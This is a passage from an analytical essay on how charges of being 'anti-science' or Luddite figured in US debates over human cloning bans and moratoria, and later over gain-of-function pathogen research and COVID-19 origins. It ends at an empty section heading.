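The best-known accusation of Luddism came in a 1997 declaration by thirty members of the International Academy of Humanism, a group of secular intellectuals. The signers included Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA; the biologists Richard Dawkins and E. O. Wilson; the philosophers Isaiah Berlin and W. V. Quine; and the novelist Kurt Vonnegut. They feared that "ancient theological scruples" would lead to a "Luddite rejection of cloning", and they did not want "traditionalist and obscurantist views" to obstruct useful science. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops, reprinted the closing part of the declaration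 in *Down in the lab on Christmas morn* (2000), among quotations hostile to cloning. National Review quotes an earlier passage, in which the signers blame angry opposition to such advances on the belief that human nature is "unique and sacred".

The signers defended more than laboratory research, saying it was not clear that even cloning human beings would raise moral problems too hard for human reason. They described the "Luddite option" as an attempt to limit or prohibit technologies that already exist, and said it had "never proven realistic or productive". But they compared cloning to nuclear energy and recombinant DNA, and people had restricted both with some success, recombinant DNA through the rules agreed at Asilomar. The signers were right that a religious objection gives no reason to someone who doesn't share the religion, but some objections to cloning were not religious, such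 as the likelihood that a cloned child would be born deformed.

The Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO), the industry's trade group, used the word "anti-science" against a bill by Senator Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, to ban both kinds of cloning. BIO's *A Ban on Therapeutic Cloning Hurts American Science* argues that "Enactment of a ban is anti-science" because ideology would dictate the priorities of medical research, and because the government had never before made biotechnology research a crime. BIO also warned that some of the world's best cell biologists would move to Britain, which allowed research cloning. Its argument was largely about American leadership and investment. BIO called a policy anti-science, which is less personal than calling someone a Luddite, but a reader could easily apply the word to the bill's supporters.

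House members were blunter on July 31, 2001, when they debated a similar bill by Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican and a doctor. The bill would have made cloning a human embryo for any purpose punishable by up to ten years in prison. According to the Congressional Record (2001), Jerrold Nadler of New York asked the House not to tell Galileo that the sun goes around the world. Zoe Lofgren of California said the country was a democracy, "not a Theocracy". Jim McDermott of Washington, also a doctor, compared members to a house of cardinals and called the debate a "papal event".

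The accusers sometimes got the science or the bill wrong. Lofgren described paralysed monkeys that had regained some movement after treatment with stem cells from cloning. F. James Sensenbrenner, who was managing the bill, replied that the researchers had used adult stem cells, which the bill would not affect. McDermott said that the bill would let doctors put hippopotamus cells, but not human cells, into diabetics. But the bill affected research on human stem cells only if the cells came from a cloned embryo.

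Some supporters of the ban made the charge easier to believe. Sensenbrenner spoke of "Frankenstein science", Joseph Pitts compared cloning to Nazi eugenics, and Tom DeLay warned of an "ungoverned monstrous science".

Bill Delahunt, a Massachusetts Democrat, criticized the Weldon bill without accusing its supporters of being anti-science. The bill would also have made it a crime to import a treatment derived from a cloned embryo, so an American could have gone to prison for bringing one home from abroad. Delahunt said this barred "not only the tree but the fruit". He also objected that the subcommittee had held only one hearing, at which just four witnesses testified for five minutes each. He planned to vote against both the ban and the rival bill, which would have allowed research cloning, because he didn't think he knew enough to choose.

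### Kass, the left and the willing Luddites

Leon Kass was the opponent of cloning whom it was hardest to call ignorant of science. He had been a young researcher in molecular biology at the National Institutes of Health in 1967, when he first argued against human cloning in print. He was answering Joshua Lederberg, the geneticist who later reviewed Weizenbaum's book and who had written about the advantages of cloning people with superior genes. Thirty years later, Kass, in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, made an argument that seemed to invite the charge of irrationality. It has four steps:

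1. People of many kinds, including atheists and scientists, find human cloning repulsive.
2. Some acts, such as incest between consenting adults or eating human flesh, horrify people more than any argument against them can explain.
3. Nobody thinks the horror is suspect because the arguments fall short, so repugnance can express a wisdom that people can't fully put into words.
4. Repugnance at cloning is of this kind.

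Kass admitted that "Revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. That makes the fourth step hard to defend, because people have felt the same certainty about things that turned out to be harmless, and they can't tell from the feeling alone whether they are wrong again. Kass needed other reasons to class cloning with incest, and he had some. He feared that parents would come to see a child whose genes they had chosen as a product, and that a child would suffer from being a living copy of someone else. Critics can dispute these predictions as they would any others. The appeal to repugnance is closer to Weizenbaum's question about why a scientist's decision to stop has to be explained, and it has the same weakness.

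The declaration's signers had blamed religion, but many critics of cloning were on the secular left. In March 2002, more than a hundred of them signed the Center for Genetics and Society's *Open Letter to US Senate on Human Cloning* (2002), which asked senators to ban reproductive cloning and put a moratorium on research cloning. They described themselves as strong supporters of reproductive rights and biomedical research, and called the moratorium "a middle ground" between a permanent ban and unrestricted approval. The signers included the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher and the heads of Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace USA.

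Others on the left supported a ban on both kinds. Naomi Klein, Norman Mailer, Howard Zinn and several biologists signed The Nation's *Statement in Support of Legislation to Prohibit Cloning*. They feared "a commercial eugenics movement", and thought that a market in human eggs would tempt women into risky hormone treatment and surgery. Theodore Roszak, the critic of technological society whom McCarthy had cited in 1976 to characterize Weizenbaum's position, also signed. The argument about women's health doesn't depend on Roszak's view of technology, though it would have been reasonable to suspect him of Luddism.

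At least one opponent of cloning gladly called himself a Luddite. In *For Luddite Humanism*, published in First Things, David Carlin, a sociologist and former Democratic state senator in Rhode Island, sorted the reactions to cloning into three parties: the Instant Dehumanizers, who welcomed it, the Gradual Dehumanizers, who would let it arrive little by little, and the Moral Luddites, to whom he belonged. He was writing after scientists at George Washington University split human embryos in 1993, not in response to the academy's declaration. He argued that anyone who accepted a right to abortion had no principled ground for opposing cloning, and called cloning the less obnoxious of the two. His sarcasm made the insult less effective, but he also confirmed what people who used it suspected, because for him the dispute really was about abortion, which was not true of Kitcher or Klein.

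### Three proposals to wait

On March 4, 1997, President Clinton barred the use of federal money for human cloning and asked private laboratories to pause voluntarily. In May, the World Medical Association called on researchers in its *WMA Resolution on Cloning* (1997) to abstain voluntarily until people had fully considered the scientific, ethical and legal issues. A commission that Clinton had asked for advice then recommended a law against reproductive cloning that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it.

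Mainstream scientists did not want to clone babies, so they gave up little by observing this pause. It did not restrain people outside the mainstream. The Center for Public Integrity recounts that Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist, announced in January 1998 that he would open cloning clinics, and that the Raelians, a religion that worships UFOs, offered to help parents clone their children. The pause also did not clearly cover research. In November 2001 a Massachusetts company, Advanced Cell Technology, announced that it had made the first cloned human embryos, which soon died.

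Brownback responded by proposing a six-month moratorium on both kinds of cloning. In the Congressional Record's *Moratorium on Cloning* (2001), he called it a timeout for hearings and complained that a company's privately hired ethics board was deciding a huge question for humanity. Bill Frist, a Republican senator and doctor who said he strongly supported embryonic stem cell research, argued that any benefits of cloning were too far off for six months to matter. The Democrat Max Baucus answered that the moratorium would halt a promising line of research. He proposed making reproductive cloning a crime and leaving the research alone.

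Baucus did not call anyone anti-science. The sponsors of the six-month timeout had already made up their minds, which gave him a reason to distrust it, but he did not mention this. Frist had said in the same debate that preventing the birth of a clone would ultimately require a ban on all cloning, since nobody could stop a doctor from implanting an embryo once it existed. Having already decided does not make the sponsors' request dishonest, because other senators might have used the time to reach their own decisions.

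The Senate never gave the proposed pause a fair test. Its supporters combined it in one amendment with a plan to drill for oil in the Arctic, and attached the amendment to a bill on railway workers' pensions. California Healthline's *Senate Votes To Delay Human Cloning Debate Until January* reports that senators voted 94–1 against forcing a vote, but they were rejecting the package as much as the pause. BioCentury's *Senate cloning vote deferred* (2001) adds that the sponsors gave up because they could not find 60 votes and because the Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, had renewed a promise to hold a vote on cloning early in 2002. "We dodged a bullet," an official of the American Society for Cell Biology told Agres in *Cloning Controversy Re-emerges in US*.

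The third proposal had much more thought behind it. President Bush had created a Council on Bioethics and made Kass its chairman. Its members agreed unanimously in *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002) that the government should ban reproductive cloning. Ten also wanted a four-year moratorium on research cloning, and seven wanted to let the research go ahead under regulation.

The two groups disagreed about what people could learn by waiting. The majority thought that scientists could use the four years to find out from animal experiments whether research cloning would work as promised, and whether some other method could supply matching cells without destroying embryos. The minority replied that no amount of animal research could provide the necessary understanding of human diseases, and that scientists could discover what research cloning was worth only by doing it. They also denied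 that spare embryos from fertility clinics could yield the same benefits.

The majority and minority also disagreed about incentives. The majority argued that scientists who were already free to clone embryos would have little reason to help design regulations, whereas a moratorium would force both sides to make their case in public. The minority wanted rules on licensing, egg donors and the handling of embryos to be in place before the work went ahead, which would have created a similar incentive without a fixed delay. But somebody would still have had to write those rules, and researchers with private money were free to start immediately.

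The moral disagreement was about the embryo. Most of the minority thought that an early embryo deserved special respect but was not equal to a person, and would have allowed research only in its first fourteen days. The majority answered that "special respect" meant little if laboratories could create embryos in bulk and use them up. They also argued that people unsure about the embryo's status had reason to hold back, since society would be creating human life purely to use it.

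The ten members who supported a moratorium wanted it for different reasons. Some believed that research cloning could never be ethical and hoped to win the argument while it lasted. Others wanted time to build a regulatory system that would let the work begin. A researcher could fairly have worried that the first group would keep asking for another four years. But the Council stated this division openly, and the majority wrote that choosing a moratorium over a lasting ban "signals a high regard for the value of biomedical research".

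"Anti-science" is a poor description of the Council, since its two sides gave the same account of the biology and signed the same report. Several of the majority were doctors, though the most eminent laboratory scientists, Elizabeth Blackburn and Janet Rowley, were in the minority. When the White House dropped Blackburn from the Council in 2004, she complained publicly that politics was distorting its treatment of science. Her complaint was about how particular people had handled evidence, and readers could check it against the Council's reports.

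### Two chambers and a declaration

The House had passed Weldon's ban by 265 votes to 162, as Voteview's *107th Congress > House > Vote 302* (2001) records, after rejecting by 178 to 249 the bill that would have allowed research cloning. The ban then stalled in the Senate. In April 2002, National Journal's *Cloning Begets Diverse Factions* (2002) described the two sides as in "a virtual deadlock", and talks about a separate vote broke down in June. Brownback then tried to add a ban on patenting cloned human life to a terrorism insurance bill, but senators voted 65 to 31 to limit debate, which shut his amendment out, as the Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *Cloning Amendment Thwarted in Senate* explains. In February 2003 the House passed the full ban again, by 241 votes to 155. Republicans now controlled the Senate, but Christian Headlines' *The Battle of the Ban* reported that Brownback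 still had to win over some 20 undecided senators. He did not succeed, and Congress did not enact the full ban, the moratorium or even a ban on reproductive cloning alone.

In September 2003, 63 scientific academies from around the world called for a worldwide ban on reproductive cloning that would leave research cloning legal, in a statement by their international network, IAP (2003). They cited the high rate of deformity and death among cloned animals, but wrote that even if the technique became safe, this "would not of itself warrant the lifting of a ban", because strong ethical, social and economic objections would remain. The signers of the 1997 declaration had called a very similar position Luddite. Since the academies were willing to prohibit a use of science on moral grounds, they would have been inconsistent if they had called other people anti-science merely for having moral grounds.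 They could still argue that the moral case against research cloning was weaker, and that a full ban would give up more knowledge.

The United Nations deadlocked over the same question as the Senate. Nearly every country opposed reproductive cloning, but one group, with American support, wanted a treaty against both reproductive and research cloning, while another wanted a treaty against reproductive cloning only. They agreed on no treaty. In March 2005 the General Assembly voted 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, for a declaration asking members to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Governments could interpret "inasmuch" as they liked, and the declaration was not binding. Britain, China and South Korea, which all allowed research cloning, voted against it.

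### Why the full ban failed

The charge did not stop the House from passing the ban by more than 100 votes after members heard about Galileo and the Pope. The Senate had already blocked a similar ban in February 1998, about four years before BIO's paper, when the bill got only 42 of the 60 votes it needed to overcome a filibuster. Its backers told the Center for Public Integrity that heavy lobbying and bad drafting had defeated it. They also accused their opponents of fearmongering. One of the bill's drafters said that "the other side was trying to scare the general public" by claiming that it would hamper research.

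Patients' groups had much more influence than the charge did. Carl Feldbaum, BIO's president, told National Journal, in *Lobbyists Line Up Over Cloning* (2001), that disease groups were "by far the most powerful witnesses on issues", more so than universities or individual scientists. He had reason to talk up his own industry's influence, so his crediting the disease groups instead is fairly good evidence. Their effect is easiest to see in senators who opposed abortion but not research cloning. Orrin Hatch spoke of patients with diabetes and paralysis who had come to him, and said it would be terrible to refuse them help "because of an ethical concept". Connie Mack, who voted against the 1998 bill and later lobbied for research cloning, had had cancer, as had several members of his family. Zell Miller, a Democrat, cited his son's diabetes and his late mother's Alzheimer's disease. These men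 were responding to the hope of a cure, and there is no sign that they feared being compared to the Inquisition.

Money probably helped as well. BIO spent $1.63 million on lobbying in the first half of 2001, and the National Right to Life Committee spent $418,000. But BIO's total also covers lobbying on patents, taxes and the industry's other concerns, and the committee's leaves out its grassroots campaigns.

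Abortion politics gave the full ban most of its committed supporters but made a compromise nearly impossible. Anti-abortion groups opposed any bill that prohibited only reproductive cloning, because it would have let scientists create embryos as long as they destroyed them. Groups that supported abortion rights feared that a law protecting embryos would be used against abortion. Each side could block the other, and both preferred no law to the other side's law. This is the best explanation of why cloning a human being did not become a federal crime, even though about 90 per cent of the country opposed it.

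Some evidence suggests that the charge had an indirect effect. National Journal reported that anti-abortion groups were publicly playing down their part in the campaign so that environmentalists and other allies on the left could approach liberal senators. Richard Doerflinger of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops welcomed these allies because they offered arguments that did "not rely on the pro-life argument". The campaigners evidently thought that looking like a religious movement would lose them votes. But it might have lost them those votes even if nobody had said "Luddite", because many senators did not share their view of embryos.

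The claim that a ban would delay cures almost certainly changed votes. Lofgren cited a letter from 44 scientific institutions that made this claim, about 40 Nobel laureates signed a petition for research cloning, and patients' groups repeated the claim constantly. The accusation that the ban's supporters were enemies of science had little detectable further effect.

### How the forecasts turned out

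Both sides made forecasts, and some of them were easy to check:

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| The head of Advanced Cell Technology, December 2001: cells from cloned embryos would be ready within six months and save 3,000 lives a day | Nobody obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo until 2013 |
| The actor Michael J. Fox, quoted by a patients' group: President Bush could oversee a cure for Parkinson's disease | There was no cure when Bush left office in 2009 |
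| BIO: leading cell biologists would leave for Britain | Scientists in Oregon made the first such cells |
| Senator Bob Smith, August 2002: a ban on reproductive cloning alone could not work, and a doctor already claimed three clone pregnancies | Nobody has produced evidence of a cloned child |

The first and last of these come from Smith's speech in the Congressional Record (2002). In December 2002 the company Clonaid announced that a cloned baby had been born, but it never released the genetic tests it had promised, as Johnson noted in *Human Cloning* (2003). Britain made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001 while licensing cloning for research, and no cloned child followed. This is the closest thing to a test of the claim that the two kinds of cloning could not be separated, but it was a weak test, because researchers could hardly make a healthy cloned embryo for any purpose.

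In 2004 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk announced that he had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo, and in 2005 that he had made eleven stem cell lines this way, nearly all matched to patients. Supporters of research cloning cited him as proof that America was falling behind. In January 2006 investigators at his university concluded that he had fabricated the results. He had used more than 2,000 eggs from over a hundred women, some of whom were paid and two of whom worked in his laboratory.

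The journal Science had published both papers, so the fraud does not show that the people who had believed him were careless about science. But it confirmed the left's warning about eggs. In the 2001 debate Jim Greenwood, who sponsored the bill to allow research cloning, had ridiculed the idea that women would line up for painful procedures to supply laboratories, asking, "Does anybody think that is going to happen?"

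Greenwood also made the most accurate forecast in the debate. He said that scientists would study a handful of cloned eggs until they understood how an ordinary cell turns into a stem cell, and could then treat patients with their own cells and need no more embryos. The academies named the same long-term goal in 2003. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi of Kyoto University turned mouse skin cells into stem cells by adding four genes. They and an American group did the same with human cells in 2007. These cells, called induced pluripotent stem cells, behave much like embryonic ones and can match the patient. Ian Wilmut, who had led the team that made Dolly, dropped his plans for human cloning that year in favour of the new method. Greenwood's one mistake was to expect that the research would require cloned human eggs, which Yamanaka did not use.

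Scientists in Oregon finally obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, but by then few laboratories wanted to use such a difficult method, and no treatment has come from it. Nadler's claim that a ban would be "a sentence of death to millions of Americans" was therefore badly wrong. Smith made the stronger argument, quoting a biotech executive who considered customised treatments from cloned embryos commercially hopeless.

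Smith's own side was too confident about adult stem cells, its alternative to cloning. He told the Senate that a University of Minnesota researcher had found an "ultimate stem cell" in adult bone marrow that could form every tissue in the body. Other laboratories struggled to reproduce the finding, and in 2024 *Nature* retracted the main paper because of problems with its images. Smith also stressed that embryonic stem cells had never worked in a human trial. Since then, some people with severe type 1 diabetes have stopped needing insulin injections after doctors gave them cells grown from uncloned embryonic stem cells. Those patients have to take drugs to prevent rejection of the cells, the problem cloning was meant to solve.

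If Congress had promptly adopted the Council's four-year moratorium, it would have expired at about the time Yamanaka published his results in mice. In hindsight, the moratorium would have done patients almost no harm, and the majority was right to suspect that a less troubling method might turn up. But nobody could have known this in 2002, and the minority's view that the research deserved a trial was reasonable. The new method also relied heavily on work that many opponents of cloning had wanted to stop. Yamanaka chose his candidate genes largely from studies of mouse embryonic stem cells, and the scientists who repeated his result in human cells judged their success by comparing those cells with cells from human embryos.

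## What did the charge do in the dispute over gain-of-function research?

In 2011 two teams of virologists changed H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and transmit flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but nearly all of them had caught it from birds. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam gave the virus a few mutations and passed it from ferret to ferret until it spread without contact. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin combined an H5 surface protein with the flu virus that caused the 2009 pandemic. Both teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a pandemic and which mutations health officials should watch for in birds.

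Critics feared that a virus like this could escape and kill millions. Scientists argued about such experiments for the next decade, mostly without accusing each other of hostility to science. The word "anti-science" became prominent only after COVID-19, when this dispute merged with the one over the pandemic's origin.

### The flu researchers' own pause

In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, asked the journals Science and Nature to leave the methods out of the two papers. Its chairman, Paul Keim, who had spent his career studying anthrax, said he could not think of a scarier pathogen than the new flu. Fouchier himself had called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

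The virologist Peter Palese, who had helped to reconstruct the extinct 1918 flu virus, responded to the board in Nature with an article titled "Don't censor life-saving science". He came close to accusing the board of obscurantism, with some basis, since it did want to keep knowledge from most readers. But he was objecting to a particular recommendation, and he could cite a relevant precedent, because the board had let his group publish the 1918 work in full.

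In January 2012, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the two papers' lead authors and 37 colleagues themselves declared a 60-day pause. They agreed not to make H5N1 viruses that spread more easily between mammals, or to experiment with the ones they already had. They defended the work as safe and important, but wanted to give governments and other organisations time to decide how best to handle the opportunities and problems it had created.

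Nobody could plausibly call this pause anti-science, because the researchers who declared it were doing the experiments themselves. They extended it several times and ended it in January 2013, when forty researchers said that enough countries had settled the conditions for safe work. By then both papers had appeared in full, after the board reversed its advice. In February 2013 the US government issued new rules for H5N1 and some other pathogens, Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. A critic could complain that the researchers were judging their own case, but they kept to the pause for six times as long as they had promised.

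### Two statements in 2014

Accidents at American government laboratories restarted the argument in the summer of 2014. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax. The agency had also sent another laboratory a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom at the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

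In July the Cambridge Working Group, made up of scientists and other experts who had met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, issued a statement calling for researchers to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until somebody had made a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits and compared them with those of safer methods. Its founders included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, the molecular biologist Richard Ebright and the microbiologist David Relman, who became the best-known critics of this research. Two other founders, Arturo Casadevall and Michael Imperiale, edited microbiology journals and later helped to write the best-known warning about an anti-science movement.

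A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied within weeks. Its founders, who included Fouchier and Kawaoka, were confident that trained people in secure laboratories could study dangerous pathogens safely. They argued that the benefits of research are often unexpected and take years to appear, which makes any calculation of risks and benefits unreliable. This is a fair point about basic research, but it weakens confident claims of benefit as much as confident claims of danger.

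The two groups disagreed about how often laboratories have accidents, how far an infection would spread and how much the experiments could teach. These are scientific questions, at least in principle. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, by the critics Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), borrowed a rule from the Nuremberg Code on medical experiments that researchers should endanger human life only if the benefits are large enough and no safer method can provide them. The code protects volunteers, who can refuse to take part, but Lipsitch and Galvani applied it to people around the world who might catch an escaped virus and had never been asked to accept the risk.

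*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis from 2016, explains why the critics insisted on comparing methods. If a safe experiment would help nearly as much as a dangerous one in designing a vaccine, the dangerous one deserves credit only for the difference. Virologists usually listed everything they had learned from their experiments, which made the benefits look larger than the critics thought they were.

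### One in ten thousand, or once in 33 billion years

Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, published the most widely discussed estimate of the risk in the journal mBio in December 2014. They calculated it in four steps:

1. American high-containment laboratories had reported four accidental infections in roughly 2,000 laboratory-years of work with regulated pathogens, or a 0.2 per cent chance per laboratory per year.
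2. Models of flu outbreaks put the chance that one infected worker would start an uncontrollable epidemic at between 5 and 60 per cent.
3. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of about 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory per year that the work would cause a pandemic.
4. Multiplying that chance by the number of people a pandemic might kill gives an average of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work.

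The final figure is an average over many hypothetical years, and in almost all of them nobody dies. It is also based on the assumption that the new virus would spread among people about as well as ordinary flu does, which experiments on ferrets can't establish. The upper estimate is 700 times the lower one, mostly because nobody knew how deadly such a virus would be.

Fouchier replied in the same journal the following year that accident records from other laboratories, working with other pathogens, had little bearing on his own. His staff worked in pairs, handled infected ferrets in sealed cabinets and were vaccinated against H5N1, and they would receive antiviral drugs and go into quarantine after any exposure. He lowered his estimate of the risk for each precaution and concluded that his laboratory would start a chain of infections less than once in 33 billion years.

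Fouchier was right that an average rate may be unfair to an unusually careful laboratory, and four accidents are very few to base a rate on. But his own figure isn't credible, because it assumes that each precaution works almost independently of the others, and one tired or dishonest worker can defeat several at once. In the accidents of 2014, staff sent out material without realising that it was dangerous, so the recipients didn't take the precautions that would have protected them. Even the critics' lowest estimate is about three million times Fouchier's. With experts this far apart, asking for an independent assessment was reasonable and shouldn't have been treated as ignorance.

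### The funding pause and the 2017 framework

The critics got much of what they wanted in October 2014. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the US health department stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments on potential pandemic pathogens and asked the biosecurity board for recommendations. The pause covered work that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier to mammals or more able to spread between them through the air. SARS and MERS are coronaviruses that caused deadly outbreaks before COVID-19. The pause did not cover testing natural viruses unless the tests were likely to have those effects. The government asked scientists who already had funding for such work to pause it voluntarily.

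The pause affected 21 projects, according to Francis Collins, the NIH director at the time. NIH then exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. One complaint had been that testing treatments required MERS viruses altered to infect mice. NIH also let Ralph Baric, a coronavirus expert at the University of North Carolina, finish an experiment that put the spike protein of a bat virus onto a SARS virus. The exceptions suggest that the original order was too broad, but also that officials would listen to specific objections.

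The pause lasted just over three years. *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate*, a commentary from early 2016, warned that important work might never happen, or might move elsewhere, if the government took too long. The complaint was about slow officials, and it came from people who wanted clear rules. They had reason to worry, because the board had approved a framework for overseeing other risky research in 2007, and nearly five years went by without a policy until the H5N1 papers forced one.

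In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review system. Projects now needed a special review before funding if they might enhance a pathogen likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to make many of them seriously ill. Viruses found in nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous. The critics had shown that experts could restrict some research, assess it and then allow it. But reviewers worked in private, and in early 2019 the press discovered that they had approved new flu experiments by Fouchier and Kawaoka. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, asked the government to publish the reviews in advance. Their paper appeared on January 22, 2020, when the new coronavirus had been spreading in Wuhan for several weeks.

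### The virus's origin takes over the argument

Wuhan has a leading laboratory for the study of bat coronaviruses, and some of its work had American funding. Many people therefore suspected that SARS-CoV-2 had escaped from the laboratory. Most virologists thought that, like the first SARS virus, it had passed to people from an animal, probably at a market that sold live wildlife.

In February 2020, a group of scientists wrote in The Lancet that they "strongly condemn conspiracy theories" that the COVID-19 virus was not natural. The next month, five scientists wrote in "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2" that they did not believe any laboratory-based scenario was plausible. Messages released by congressional investigators in 2023 showed that some of the five had privately taken the possibility of a lab escape much more seriously a few weeks earlier. *Breaking Trust*, a review of how American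 health officials communicated during the pandemic, counts their handling of this question among the failures that cost them public confidence.

One of the five authors defended the paper in the University of Sydney's *Covid conspiracies hamper our ability to prevent next pandemic* (2025). He denies that officials pressed the group to promote a natural origin or rewarded it with grants, and says that the group seriously considered a laboratory origin. Scientists may well change their minds within weeks when new data arrive. He also writes that the idea of a laboratory origin "is not, in itself, a conspiracy theory", though the Lancet statement gave readers a different impression in 2020.

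In May 2021, 18 scientists, including Lipsitch and Relman, wrote in Science that both theories remained viable and needed a proper investigation. Baric signed too, although he had collaborated with the Wuhan laboratory and stood to lose a great deal if people distrusted such research. Scientific American's *Divisive COVID ‘Lab Leak’ Debate Prompts Dire Warnings from Researchers* reported that, by then, some researchers feared the rhetoric was encouraging online bullying and anti-Asian harassment.

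The origin of the virus could not settle the older dispute over gain-of-function research. Laboratories might still release a worse virus even if this one came from an animal. If it came from a laboratory, a researcher might have caught it while collecting bats or growing a natural virus, without enhancing it. But a pandemic that had killed millions made the danger easy to imagine, and many people began to treat the arguments about the virus's origin and gain-of-function research as the same.

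### "An anti-science, fear-based movement"

Scientists who wanted tighter rules and scientists who feared them both made their case in the winter of 2022–23. In December, *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* (Pannu, Palmer and colleagues, including Relman, Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2022) called for a reset of policy in the United States and abroad. A week later, four journal editors, including Casadevall and Imperiale, published an editorial, *Virology in Peril and the Greater Risk To Science* (2022). The biosecurity board was about to recommend reviews for a wider range of viruses. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in the New York Times that its proposals followed a decade of debate, and that the board had begun discussing them in January 2020, before the pandemic interrupted its work.

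On January 26, 2023, a day before the board met to approve its proposals, Goodrum, Lowen and colleagues (2023) called for rational discourse in *Virology under the Microscope*, which more than 150 virologists signed. They expected the new Congress to hold hearings and offered to help, but they feared that some people would use the hearings to discredit virologists and, "whether intentional or not", to "add fuel to an anti-science, fear-based movement".

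This sentence is more careful than most uses of the charge. It describes a movement that already exists and warns that other people may strengthen it unintentionally. Casadevall and Imperiale had asked for a halt in 2014, so they probably didn't think that every critic of these experiments hated science. The commentary also says that some experiments have risks that outweigh their benefits, and that rules should prevent those experiments.

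Elsewhere the paper was less careful, blaming "a small but vocal group of individuals" for confusing the public without naming anyone. A reader could not tell whether this meant people who made up stories about bioweapons or scientists like Lipsitch, who had published calculations. Those scientists could reasonably feel accused, but they had no quotation or claim to answer.

In their commentary, Goodrum and colleagues also missed the critics' point about gain-of-function research. They noted that scientists routinely give organisms new functions, and listed 22 useful examples, such as bacteria that make insulin, plants that survive drought and viruses that help to build better batteries. Critics did not want to stop such work. Only two of the examples, on bird flu and bat coronaviruses, are plainly the kind they wanted to restrict. Another example was an Australian attempt to control mice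 with a mousepox virus altered to make them infertile. Goodrum and colleagues did not mention that the same researchers later added a different gene to mousepox and accidentally produced a virus that killed even vaccinated mice.

The virologists wrote that "such decisions should not be legislated" and that scientists with the relevant expertise should make them, with oversight from Congress. Legislators do write clumsy rules about technical subjects, and statutes are hard to change. But virologists know much more about viruses than about human error, terrorism or how much risk the public is willing to bear. They also stood to lose grants under stricter rules. That doesn't make them wrong, but it gives other people a reason to want a say.

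### The 2024 article and the replies

The charge became more direct in September 2024, when the Journal of Virology published *The harms of promoting the lab leak hypothesis for SARS-CoV-2 origins*. Its abstract says that the theory dominates media attention without strong evidence, and that "the resulting anti-science movement" endangers researchers, research and pandemic preparation. "Anti-science" was also a keyword. The lead author was James Alwine, a virologist who had signed the 2023 commentary. He had 40 co-authors, according to Science-Based Medicine's *How conspiracy theories like COVID-19 lab leak harm science and public health*, which found the paper's argument compelling.

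The 2023 commentary had warned that hearings might feed a movement, but the abstract of this article presents the movement as a result of the theory. This is hard to accept as a general account because organised hostility to vaccines is much older than COVID-19. The article has a stronger case about attacks on researchers, some of whom had received threats. These attacks were wrong whether or not the theory was true.

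The article's supporters also tried to show that the theory was unreasonable. The columnist Michael Hiltzik argued that believing it requires assuming a vast conspiracy of scientists and officials in two countries, since some sign of an accident would otherwise have surfaced. A secret known to hundreds of people would probably have leaked, but an accident could have involved one infected worker with mild symptoms, and very few people might have understood what had happened.

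Alwine and four co-authors had been more cautious a year earlier, writing in *A Critical Analysis of the Evidence for the SARS-CoV-2 Origin Hypotheses* (Alwine, Casadevall et al., 2023) that the debate continued mainly because "we do not have access to some relevant data". In 2025, an advisory group to the World Health Organization similarly found that the available evidence pointed towards an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the information the group had requested. By contrast, *Assessing the Origin of the COVID19 Pandemic Is Still Important* finds "very little direct evidence" for an animal origin after six years and argues that a laboratory origin is likely. Given this uncertainty, "anti-science" is too strong a word for someone who merely suspects a leak, though it fits people who invent evidence or would dismiss any finding from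 a virologist.

The most direct published answer to the virologists came from David Bahry, a biologist at Carleton University. Bahry (2023), in *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics*, made three objections to the 2023 commentary:

- The origin of the virus was still unknown.
- Scientists had dismissed a laboratory origin too early, and were now losing public trust by denying that they had done so.
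- Risky experiments brought fewer benefits than the commentary implied.

The second objection is the most damaging. The commentary says that most virologists had been open-minded about the virus's origin. That may be true, but the public had mainly heard from those who were not. The commentary also cites a 2020 article by Relman among its sources for the view that an animal origin has the strongest support, but Relman argued in that article that the origin was unknown and that investigators should consider a laboratory accident.

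Lipsitch and Relman mostly responded by continuing to propose rules. Ebright was more combative. He told a Senate hearing in August 2022 that gain-of-function research had no practical civilian use and that the agencies that fund it should not also regulate it. He has also alleged that "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2" involved misconduct. Virologists therefore faced one group of critics who wanted better reviews and another who thought the field had deceived the public. A warning about an anti-science movement gave the first group little reason to side with the virologists.

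### The rules of 2024 and the order of 2025

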